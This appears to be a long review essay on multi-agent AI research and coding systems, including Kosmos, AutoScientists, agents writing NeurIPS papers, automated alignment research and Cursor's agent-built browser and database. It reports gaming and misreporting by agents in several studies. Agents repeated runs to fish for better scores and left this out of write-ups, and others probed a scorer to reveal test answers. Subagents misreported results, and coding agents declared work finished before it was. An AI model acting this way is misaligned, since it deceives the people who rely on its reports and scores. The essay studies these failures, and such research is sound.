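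Each step depended on the previous result, and one step overturned the hypothesis it was meant to test. The work was goal-directed, and the record preserved the question and the results between runs. The researchers found the same pattern, with smaller changes, in another group's mouse data, and a similar trend in human cells.

### How far to trust the reports

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The experts did their own analyses or looked for support in the literature, and could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

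| Kind of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

Kosmos was weakest at the work a lead scientist would usually do. Mitchener and colleagues think it tends to confuse statistically significant results with important ones. Evaluators also noticed that it overstated its claims and sometimes went off in unexpected directions, so a shared record does not prevent drift.

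The developers say that one project does months of human work. They first estimated this by assuming 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis, which puts 1,500 papers and 166 analyses at about 707 hours, or 4.1 working months. Seven groups of collaborating scientists estimated that the findings would have taken them 6.1 months on average. The scientists' estimates roughly doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, a fourfold increase in cycles. The number of findings they considered valuable rose more steadily.

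Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries. Three match results other scientists had already reached, and four add something new. The researchers checked these with further data analysis. Laboratory tests of one, that a protein may protect the heart from scarring, were still under way when they wrote.

People also do a lot of work before and after each project. They clean and label the data, and in some early trials Kosmos reached different findings when the data was prepared differently. They cannot intervene between cycles. At the end, experts must work through reports with about 25 claims per discovery, and the developers know of no reliable automatic way to tell which claims are true, new and important.

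### Has anyone removed the lead?

The obvious test of what a lead scientist adds is to remove it and change nothing else. Gottweis and colleagues tested all six kinds of worker in Co-Scientist by changing or removing parts of what they do, but none of these tests removed the Supervisor or the persistent memory. When the reviewers were given ideas that had already been published, they rated them 6.14 out of ten for novelty without web search and 2.38 with it. The Evolution agent raised the share of correct top answers on a set of hard science questions from 70.9% to 75.4%, but the margin of error includes no improvement.

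*PublicAgent* (2025) describes a similar system that answers questions using public datasets. Its designers removed four specialists one at a time and had the orchestrator do the missing specialist's work. For all five models tested, reports made without the analysis specialist lost at least 76% of comparisons with the full system. This supports dividing the work, but it doesn't show what the orchestrator adds, because the orchestrator was present in every test.

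The experiment closest to removing a lead is in *AblateCell* (2026), which describes an agent that reproduces published models of living cells and then tests which of their parts matter. Normally, one component plans and another carries out the plan. When a single agent did both, the success rate fell from 88.9% to 65.4% and the cost rose by 55%. The single agent had trouble managing its context and keeping planning separate from execution. A separate planner therefore helped, but the single agent could still plan, and the experiment did not test whether the planner needed to persist.

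Other recent systems use a lead for a narrower job. In *TianJi* (2026), which studies the atmosphere, researcher agents debate hypotheses over several rounds while a host agent scores them. A chief scientist agent then reviews the results and picks the final hypothesis. A fresh instance could do this, as long as it was given the revised hypotheses.

Comparisons between whole systems do not show what a lead scientist agent adds either. In the test by Ravideshik and Kejriwal, FARS scored highest. Its four agents, for ideas, planning, experiments and writing, share a file system as memory. Its papers averaged between 2.14 and 2.47 out of 5, depending on the grading model, while the other systems ranged from 1.00 to 1.87. But all the systems worked from proposals that FARS had written, and FARS had 160 graphics processors for its experiments. For each version of the AI Scientist, a language model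 also merged papers on three different ideas into one, which probably did not help their scores.

None of these studies isolates the lead agent's contribution.

### A laboratory with no lead scientist

In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) built a research team with no central planner. By default it has three analysts and six experimenters, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents try to improve one program, such as a model that predicts the effects of drugs.

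A simple loop runs the agents in turn. Each one starts a new session, reads its own notes and the shared files, does one job and exits. An analyst studies the log of past experiments and adds two proposals to a queue. At least one must be bold, or the analyst must explain publicly why no bold idea is available. An experimenter takes a proposal, runs it and records the result. Failures go into a list of dead ends that everyone can read.

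If progress stalls, an analyst calls a discussion. The agents suggest new directions, criticize each other's ideas and vote on whether they have talked enough. Once a majority says yes, the participating analyst who comes last in alphabetical order writes down the new teams.

One task was to improve the training of a small language model, using five-minute experiments. AutoScientists took 34 experiments to reach a score that the single-agent system Autoresearch reached after 65. Starting from an already improved program, AutoScientists accepted seven changes in 93 experiments, while Autoresearch found none in 100. One of the seven was only a recalibration of the starting score. Both systems had the same limit on experiments, but AutoScientists used more tokens.

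Gao and colleagues also tested how much changing the plan partway through helped. They gave a second team the same groups and hypotheses that AutoScientists had formed, but did not let it reorganize. This second team scored 0.9794, compared with 0.9777 for the full system (lower is better). Scores varied by about 0.0007 between identical runs, so the difference is probably real, though small. A team of just one analyst and one experimenter also reached 0.9777, which suggests that this task needed little organization.

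Two of their other tests allow an estimate of the shared record's value. In one, agents could read the common files but not comment on each other's work. In the other, they could do neither.

| Task | Full system | No comments | No comments or shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which drugs block a heart channel | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Predicting communication between cells | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
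| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Training a language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

The difference between the last two columns shows what the record adds when agents cannot discuss it. The record helped greatly in the second task and slightly in the fourth, but agents did better without it in the other two. Each result comes from a single run, so some of this could be chance. Agents who all build on the same best program may also follow one another in a poor direction, and comments may help prevent this.

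The full system did best on all four tasks. But Gao and colleagues did not test a version with a lead scientist, so we don't know whether adding one would have improved it.

### A plan in one window or a record for everyone

A lead scientist agent that keeps the plan in its own context window can use information that nobody wrote down, such as a doubt about an odd result or an objection that the critic raised and then dropped. But the other agents have only the information it sends them, and if it fails, any reasons it hasn't passed on are lost.

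Many instances can work from a shared record at once, but a mistake in it can mislead them all. Gao and colleagues made agents repeat any small improvement before accepting it, because all later experiments would build on the result. Interpretations are harder to check by repetition. If the interpretations in Kosmos's record are as unreliable as those in its reports, later cycles will sometimes start from false conclusions.

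Even with a record, an agent has to choose the next experiment. In Kosmos, a model consults the record and proposes tasks, and in AutoScientists the analysts do this. Both systems therefore have coordination, but AutoScientists shows that a new session can do it each time. Co-Scientist has a Supervisor that directs the work and regularly saves the state of the run. If a new instance can resume from that saved state and do equally well, the project needs a Supervisor, but not the same instance throughout.

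## What happens when one agent keeps a research question for days?

The AI Scientist spent at most 15 hours on each question and then moved on, whatever it had found. If such systems mainly lack persistence, an agent that keeps one question for days, with plenty of money and the freedom to change its plans, should do much better. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran almost exactly this test on two questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, and the agents failed on both. Other long runs that year succeeded, including one that proved a well-known conjecture on its third day.

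### Two questions with unpublished answers

Kirgis and colleagues found two research teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS but had not yet made them public, so agents could not find the answers online. They gave an agent the central question of each paper, without the paper itself, and told it to write its own. A member of the original team, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the result like any other conference submission. Each question had one main run, so nobody could pick the best of many papers, as people did before submitting the AI Scientist's papers for peer review.

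One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights. The other concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differs from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data changes harmlessly, without knowing the right answers for the new data.

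The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 of model credit, further credit for graphics processors (GPUs), its own virtual machine and web access. A lead agent kept a research log and could start subagents with clean context windows. One subagent acted as a referee and received only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The lead could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

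The agents had five days at first. Both stopped with papers that their own referees rated "Weak Reject", so the researchers gave them another 24 hours. The researchers also worked around a fault in the scaffold and asked for a more readable final draft, but otherwise left the agents alone.

The lead agent in each run divided the work, stayed in charge throughout and could change the plan, so it closely resembles the coordinator in the argument about scheming. Its persistence was imperfect, though, because the scaffold fault forced it to restart from the project files 14 times in the alarm run and five times in the personality run, and it lost some of its context each time.

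### Two rejections

| Criterion | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

An overall score of 2 means "reject" and 1 means "strong reject". Viet Nguyen, who graded the alarm paper, objected most to its logic. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could. The alarm it recommended instead closely resembled published methods. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

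David Africa, who graded the personality paper, thought the agent had picked the five traits by hand. The paper's main measure was also close to circular, because the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait and then counted how many words typical of that trait the model used.

The engineering went much better. The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired a group of rented GPU machines that kept crashing. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors, but neither agent did. Both graders said the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early approaches.

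### Where the six days went

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and sorted the failures into five types. The first they list is poor judgment about what a publishable result requires. The personality agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. The first method gave some positive results in a quick test, so the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The alarm agent considered six approaches and had rejected them all by the fourteenth hour, based on tests too small to justify rejecting them. Each agent gave up its most ambitious aim within the first ten hours.

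The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. The alarm paper went through ten rounds of review and revision, and the referee returned "Weak Reject" every time. The agents mostly dealt with minor comments, narrowed their claims and added caveats. By the end, the personality agent's own referee criticized "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". One of the outside tools was much more lenient than the others, and both agents cited its favorable verdict in their final reports.

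A human researcher with four days left might have thrown the work away and started again. The agents could easily have done the same by starting a subagent that knew nothing of the failed approaches, but they rarely did, though they used subagents all the time for other jobs. The alarm agent instead changed its goal and wrote a paper arguing that the alarm it had been asked for could not exist. The experiment may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had none worth writing.

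The agents also used their resources badly. The personality run spent just over a third of its model credit and the alarm run about 40%. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its referee had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models have learned from human writing how much work fits into an hour, and so overlook that they can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

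The last type is drift from instructions. Early on, the agents acknowledged the rule about minimum exploration time, but they later ignored it. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have kept NeurIPS from reviewing them. Each agent had one paid credit for the strongest outside reviewing tool, but only one agent used its credit.

The logs contain no sign that the agents invented or hid results to make their papers look better. Subagents misreported results five times, and the lead agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. The lead was useful as a checker, much like the orchestrators that Kim and colleagues studied.

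### A second model, and the limits of two cases

A poor scaffold could explain much of this, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold for its models. This time the agent read its full instructions on every turn. If it stopped early, an outer loop had another instance review the paper and then set the agent to work again.

Unlike the first agent, this one spent its money too quickly. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and left nearly 100 hours unused. By the time it chose an approach to test on a larger scale, it could not afford to test it properly, and it had a few hundred dollars left for writing. It did find a real dataset that had changed over time, which the first agent had mostly done without. But its experiments were also too small, and its paper also contained nothing new.

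Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own answers. But the faults they describe, such as concluding from six failures that success is impossible, do not depend much on taste, and the scores were well below acceptance. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research.

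The length of the work was probably not the main obstacle. In an earlier experiment by the same group, an older Claude model in a similar setup built an iPhone app and released it without help.

### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a narrower problem set by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Agents had to invent a way of training language models that beats SDPO, a strong method recently invented by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen SDPO. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

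Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the two at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the rules allowed, the figure dropped to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both agents overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would mislead. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted them from its own. This failure differs from the one in the shadow evaluations, where the agents had no score to raise and hedged everything.

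Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 started to implement it but gave up after several bad experiments, even though the approach was known to work. Implementing a method was therefore still difficult, as was inventing one, and giving up too early was again part of the problem.

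### Nine agents and a score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents worked for five days on an open problem in AI safety and did far better than people. The problem is how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

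The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher scores 60% on a test, and the strong model scores 80% when it trains on correct answers. If the strong model learns from the weak teacher instead and scores 75%, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points between those scores, or 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and recovered 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

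Nine agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, worked with none in charge. Each had its own sandbox, posted findings to a shared forum and could download the others' code. People gave each agent a different broad starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and made slower progress. Dividing the work therefore helped, and a person could do it once, at the start.

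In early trials, agents that followed a fixed sequence of steps, from proposing an idea to analyzing the result, did worse than agents with no prescribed workflow. Agents that could choose their own steps ran a small test of a doubtful assumption before they committed to a full experiment. This favors goal-directed agents, although each one pursued its own line of work and none directed the whole project.

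The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they exploited this in ways the researchers had not predicted. For example, they changed the answer to a single test question to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On programming problems, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. The researchers therefore tried two of the discovered methods on other kinds of data. One worked on both mathematics and programming, and the other only on mathematics. When they adapted one of the best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

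### A new session for every experiment

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied a similar arrangement to ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small model. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

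The agents here were barely persistent. Each one started a new session for every experiment and relied on a memory file that listed what it had tried and how each attempt scored. It also read a shared literature survey, a forum and a leaderboard of all the methods so far. There was no lead agent. A separate monitor model checked each method's code against the rules, and an ordinary program returned the score. A run ended after 48 hours or when progress stopped.

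The researchers scored each method on each safety test by how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result it closed. They combined these scores using the geometric mean, so that a method could not succeed by doing well on one test and ignoring another. For example, scores of 80% and 20% combine to 40%, whereas their ordinary average is 50%. They disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for flattery to 96% for exploiting loopholes in a goal. They also improved behavior on tests that the agents had never seen.

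Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems and gave each researcher up to eight hours. The agents outscored the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because their result was the best of about 150 attempts, while the people could not revise an idea after seeing its score.

Starting an agent from a human idea made no difference, and neither did giving five agents five different human ideas. This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' result, but their directions were broad, while these ideas were specific. Wen and colleagues also found that committing to specific ideas in advance worked badly.

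In a single trial on flattery, removing the forum lowered the score from 23.3% to 17.1%. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method and hoping for a higher score by chance, as the agents in Epoch's test had done. None of these attempts became a reported result.

### A conjecture falls on the third day

Unlike those two successes, the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture required a single difficult argument to be correct from beginning to end. The conjecture concerns polynomials in many variables, where each variable is 0 or 1 and the polynomial's value stays between 0 and 1. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, states that if such a polynomial has degree *d* and its value varies by a constant amount across inputs, some variable has an influence of at least 1/poly(*d*).

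A variable's influence is how much the value changes, on average, when that variable flips. Under the bound, the largest influence can shrink as the degree *d* grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*d*. Quantum computers therefore cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture had been open since 2008, and an attempted proof in 2019 turned out to be wrong. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announces that a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof using instances of a non-public Anthropic model. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the instances studied existing results, proposed new approaches and checked intermediate reasoning.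 They had a complete proof on the third day and improved it twice afterward. The report names a person who headed the project but mentions no lead agent.

Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a formal proof, accepted all three versions. Lean is about as strong as a verifier gets, and the goal could not drift because it was one precise sentence that two people had written down years earlier. But Lean can only confirm finished steps. It can't measure how promising an unfinished approach is, so a person or a model has to choose which approach to pursue for another day. Whether model instances made all of those choices or people made some, the run succeeded at sustained work on a problem with no score to measure partial progress.

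### Lost goals, poor judgment or weak checking?

Some of the failures in the shadow evaluations look like lost goals. The page limit and the exploration rule stopped affecting what the agents did. But both agents were still working on their research questions on the last day. The alarm agent replaced its goal in response to failed experiments, so forgetting is a poor explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol made most of the same mistakes even though it read its instructions on every turn. The run with 14 restarts failed in much the same ways as the run with five, although two runs are too few to show how much the lost context mattered.

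Checking was weak in a less obvious way. The agents' referees found many of the faults that the human graders later stressed. In the final review of the alarm paper, a referee pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that all others would fail, which was also Nguyen's main objection. But the referees listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and an agent that receives "Weak Reject" ten times in a row cannot tell from those verdicts whether its tenth draft is better than its first, or whether a different approach would beat both. Nobody knows whether these referees would have accepted a good paper, because they never reviewed one.

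The agents in the two Anthropic projects received a score for every attempt, so they could try many methods without knowing in advance which was best. The agents in Epoch's test also had clear metrics but still achieved little. The bar there was higher, since they had to match a recent invention on top of a strong baseline, while Wen and colleagues compared their agents with humans who had spent a week adjusting older methods.

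Poor judgment explains the most, and *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) provides separate evidence for it. Six models proposed small experiments based on recent papers, predicted the results and ranked the experiments. Other instances then tried to run all 415. Three AI auditors and two AI judges of novelty rated 194 as sound, valuable and new. But the models' top-ranked experiments were not measurably better than the ones they had written down first. This matches the shadow evaluations, in which the agents began with good hypotheses and then chose badly among them.

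Kanke also compared each agent's predictions with those of a fresh instance of the same model, which saw only the paper and the proposed experiments. The agent had read the code and searched the literature, but its predictions were not detectably more accurate. Keeping one working state through the research did not visibly improve the agent's judgment about it. The models dated from autumn 2026, and several were newer than those in the shadow evaluations.

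In this work, an automatic score seems to substitute for judgment in a way that persistence does not. This fits current practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) reports that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Researchers could test this explanation with the alarm question. They could collect hidden datasets with real changes in them and give the agent a score for each version of its alarm. If it then built a good one, the missing score was the main problem. They could also bring in a fresh instance at the fourteenth hour, show it the log but not the draft, and let it decide whether to start again. If it chose better than the original agent, persistence caused some of the harm.

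## Why did Cursor's coding agents end up with planners?

The agents in the shadow evaluations worked on their questions for days but rarely started over when an approach failed. Cursor, a company that sells a code editor and coding agents, had similar trouble when its engineer Wilson Lin used agents to build a web browser. Lin reorganized the agents several times before they could run for a week without help. In the final design, planners divide the work and never write code. Lin has described what went wrong with each earlier design, so the project is useful evidence about what a coordinator adds, although the models also changed along the way.

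Wilson Lin chose to build a browser because published standards describe in great detail how to turn a web page's code into what appears on screen, and because anyone can see whether a page looks right. He gave these reasons in an interview with the programmer Simon Willison, which Willison (2026) summarizes in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. The browser, FastRender, began as Lin's personal project in November 2025 and became official research when he wanted to try many agents at once.

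### From one agent to twenty equals

Lin first asked a single agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, to write a detailed plan for a browser and then kept telling it to "keep going". According to Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, the agent lost track of what it was doing, got stuck on difficult details, and often announced success when the browser was far from finished. It could still write good code in small pieces.

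So Lin had an agent break the project into tasks and map which ones depended on others. Lin then started an agent on each task by hand. The work went faster, but the browser was not much better, because the agents could not communicate or report problems with the project as a whole.

Around this time Lin switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2, which followed instructions more precisely. The system could now build a simple browser without support for JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, so the first failure was partly due to the earlier model. Lin moved on to teams of agents because a single agent would have taken far too long to build a complete browser.

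Cursor's first team of agents had no leader. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and recorded its progress. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, which made the others wait. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Lin reported that agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it, tried to take a lock they already had, or changed the file without one. Twenty agents got only as much done as one to three would have.

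Lin then replaced the locks with a simpler rule. Any agent could read the file at any time, but its change failed if another agent had altered the file since it was read. This reduced the waiting but revealed that the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. None of them took on a large feature and finished it, and the team stayed busy for long periods without making progress.

The trouble with locks is weak evidence that the agents needed a leader, because better software for sharing the file might have solved it. Their avoidance of hard tasks is stronger evidence, since it continued after the locks were gone. It resembles the diffusion of responsibility in the sepsis experiment. But equal agents don't always behave this way, and another team built a compiler in 2026 with no coordinator. A scaffold that assigned the hard tasks to agents at random might also have helped, but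 Lin doesn't mention trying that.

### A planner, an executor and a judge

Next, Lin gave the agents different roles. A planner wrote down an approach and the results to aim for. It passed these to an executor, the team's only lead agent, which was responsible for completing the whole plan and could start workers for individual tasks. When the executor finished, a separate judge decided whether the project needed another round.

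This solved many of the coordination problems. Workers could concentrate on one task because another agent was responsible for the result. But each round lasted as long as its slowest worker, and the planner planned only at the start. If the agents discovered a problem halfway through, some kept going in the wrong direction until the next round.

Each round started fresh, which Lin found necessary to prevent drift and tunnel vision. An instance that has spent days on one approach has a context window full of work on that approach and arguments for it. A new instance starts with only the instructions and the current code, so it may notice that the approach isn't working.

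### An executor with nine jobs

To make the system less rigid, Lin merged the planner into the executor and later removed the judge. The new executor ran in a continuous loop and could read the code, start workers, and change the plan whenever it learned something, without waiting for a round to end. Of all Cursor's designs, this was closest to the coordinator in the argument about scheming, because one long-running agent held the goal and revised the plan.

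Because the agents didn't regularly start fresh, Lin needed other ways to prevent drift. Agents had to rewrite their notes frequently instead of adding to the end. They automatically summarized their conversations when their context windows filled up. Their instructions also reminded them to check that they were still on course and encouraged them to question earlier assumptions.

Rewriting notes matters because a growing list mixes current decisions with abandoned ones, and a new reader may not be able to tell them apart. The notes can also take up much of the context window they were supposed to save. In a smaller project, where a few agents built their own version of the SQLite database, kiankyars (2026) found that the agents couldn't work without shared notes, but that the documentation "became enormous".

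Even with these precautions, the executor began to pause at random, and it stopped launching workers and wrote the code itself. Sometimes it refused to plan and created only a few narrow tasks. It also failed to combine the workers' changes properly and declared the project finished before it was.

Lin's explanation is that the executor had too many jobs. It had to plan, explore, research, start tasks, check on workers, review code, edit code, merge changes and decide when to stop. This is plausible, but the executor also had to keep the details of all nine jobs in a single conversation. The next design reduced both the number of jobs and the amount of detail, so we can't tell which was the main problem.

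### What the root planner knows

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for everything the user asked for. It studies the current code and creates specific tasks, but writes no code. If part of the project is large enough, it starts a subplanner that takes full responsibility for that part and can start subplanners of its own. Workers carry out the tasks.

During the interview, Lin showed Willison a group of agents working on CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. After almost 46 hours, the group had nine planners, and its workers had finished 232 tasks, with another 111 in progress. One planner handled how the browser decides which style applies to which item on a page, and another handled how it reads style sheets. A typical worker had a much smaller job, such as reorganizing one part of the code.

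The root planner has the user's instructions and can look at the latest code, but it has no information about whether work on its tasks has begun or which worker has them. A worker has even less information about the project. Its instructions cover one task, and it works on its own copy of the code without contact with other workers.

When a worker finishes, it writes a single report, called a handoff, and the scaffold delivers it to the planner that requested the task. The handoff describes the work and any concerns, surprises or departures from the instructions. Suppose a worker is drawing the borders of a table and discovers that another part of the browser calculates column widths incorrectly. It can finish the borders and mention the error in its handoff, and the planner can create a task to fix it. The supervisor in the AppWorld example failed because it had no such report.

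A planner keeps receiving handoffs even after it considers its part done, so late information can still change the plan. Each planner reports to the one above it, so the root planner gets a broad view of the project without reading the details of every task. However, it can only respond to problems that the agents below it report.

It isn't clear which version of this system ran for a week. Lin's January post describes a system with both subplanners and a judge, but in the later account, Cursor removed the judge before adding subplanners. According to the January post, Cursor still needed "periodic fresh starts" even with planners.

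### Fewer checks at the bottom

For a while, an integrator agent checked all the workers' changes and combined them. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Lin removed it. Workers then combined their own changes with everyone else's.

Lin also stopped requiring every change to leave the code free of errors. Under that rule, a single typing mistake could halt the entire project, because many workers would abandon their own tasks to fix it and end up getting in each other's way. Without the rule, small errors appeared, but other agents usually fixed them soon. Lin reports that the number of errors stayed steady and suggests a final repair pass before anyone uses the software.

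At its peak, the system had about 2,000 agents, with around 300 on each machine. To reach that size, Lin's team itself divided the browser into several streams of work and ran a separate group of agents for each. A root planner would therefore have been responsible for only its own group's stream.

### Did the browser work?

Cursor announced the browser on January 14, 2026. Two days later, the programmer embedding-shapes objected in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) that the code would not compile, meaning it could not be turned into a program. An attempt to compile it produced 34 errors. Embedding-shapes checked 100 saved versions of the code, found none that compiled cleanly, and noted that Cursor had published no demonstration that others could reproduce.

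Cursor then added working instructions. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports following them on January 19 and getting a browser window. Google's home page was mostly correct, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign next to one of them. Willison's own blog was readable, with a misplaced quotation mark. A few days later, Lin showed Willison that GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but slow. JavaScript did not work because one agent had switched it off while others were still building that part.

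Critics also disputed the Cursor chief executive's claim that the agents had built the rendering engine "from-scratch". On the forum Hacker News, the user nindalf listed existing libraries in the code, including two from Servo, an open-source browser project. Lin told Willison that the agents had chosen almost all of the libraries themselves. Lin said they should perhaps have written some of those parts, but the instructions had never specified which. Because other agents hadn't finished their JavaScript engine, one agent added an existing one, which it planned to remove later.

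Gregory Terzian, a browser developer who posts as polyglotfacto, made the more basic criticism that the code for deciding when to redraw a page did not follow the web standards, even though the agents had copies of them. Terzian thinks that people need to design the architecture and that a judge agent can't replace a human expert responsible for a part of the code. On this view, more planners would not have helped, because none of them understood the standards well enough.

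Cursor's staff were modest about the browser. Lin said it was never meant for real use. Another Cursor engineer, Jonas Nelle, told *Fortune* that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today" (Goldman, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, 2026).

The week-long run shows that planners and workers can keep producing code for a long time and end up with a partly working program, but not that the project needed so many agents. Embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single agent and got a basic browser with 20,000 lines of code, compared with more than a million in Cursor's. Willison tested it for *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026) and found it displayed a blog almost perfectly. The projects aren't equivalent, since Cursor's aimed to cover far more of the web and embedding-shapes guided the agent throughout. Still, when Imustaskforhelp asked on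 Hacker News whether large teams of parallel agents were useful for anything, Willison replied that concrete evidence was still missing.

### What people decided between runs

Nobody could steer Cursor's agents during a run; Lin could only stop them. Between runs, Lin changed the instructions several times after seeing what the agents had done with the previous version.

The early instructions told agents to implement the web standards, and some spent their time on features that few websites use. The instructions didn't mention speed, so the agents neglected it until Lin added explicit requirements and time limits. The first version's design could not be extended into a complete browser, which Lin attributes to the original instructions. A later run specified which libraries the agents could not use and divided the code into separate components. The code was badly broken at the start of this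 reorganization, but the agents had it working again within a few days.

The agents could recover from broken code while pursuing a fixed goal, but when that goal led to a poor browser, a person noticed and rewrote it. Lin describes the agents as trained to follow instructions strictly, even bad ones, and credits people with the project's "taste, judgement, and direction."

### Rebuilding a database

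By July 2026, Cursor had a new version of its system. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin compares the two versions on a task that had given the old one trouble. The agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. They had no access to the original code, its tests, a working copy or the internet.

Lin graded their databases with sqllogictest, a public collection of millions of database queries with known answers. The agents didn't know the test existed. After each run, Cursor staff checked the code and records for cheating and shortcuts.

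The old and new systems each tried the task with four combinations of models, under the same time limit. In one, GPT-5.5 did both the planning and the coding, and in another, Grok 4.5 did both. In the other two, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 did the planning and Composer 2.5, a cheaper Cursor model, did the coding. After four hours, the new system's scores ranged from 73% to 85% and the old system's from 11% to 77%. All four of the new system's databases eventually passed the whole test.

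With more time, the old system also did well, passing the whole test with Fable 5 as planner and 97% of it with Opus 4.8. But its code was far longer. With Fable 5, the old system wrote 64,305 lines for the core of the database, while the new one wrote 9,908. With Opus 4.8, the figures were 19,013 and 4,645.

The difference was greatest with Grok 4.5. The old system made 68,000 commits (saved changes to the shared code) in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new system's rate, but much of this work was wasted. Lin paused the run because merge conflicts, which occur when two agents change the same lines in incompatible ways, were increasing faster and faster.

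| Runs with Grok 4.5 | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run compared | Under 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

In the old run, 1,173 different agents edited the worst file. Three of the run's 54 packages did the same general job of handling SQL, the language of database queries, because planners had duplicated each other's work.

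### One owner for each decision

This experiment compares two ways of organizing planners, so it doesn't show whether planners are better than equal agents. Lin changed four main things between the two systems.

The first was who makes design decisions. Suppose one planner is responsible for sorting and another for searching, and both need a rule for comparing a number with a piece of text. In the old system, each could invent its own rule, and the database would then sort by one and search by the other. Under the new instructions, a planner must settle such questions before delegating and make sure no two subplanners have to decide the same thing.

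Planners can still disagree, so the new system also has shared design documents. Before these were added, two planners who understood the project differently could keep undoing each other's changes indefinitely. Now a planner writes its decision in a document, and any code that depends on the decision contains a reference to it. The compiler, which turns the code into a program a computer can run, checks these references. If two planners write contradictory documents, a separate agent reconciles them, and the references show which code has to change.

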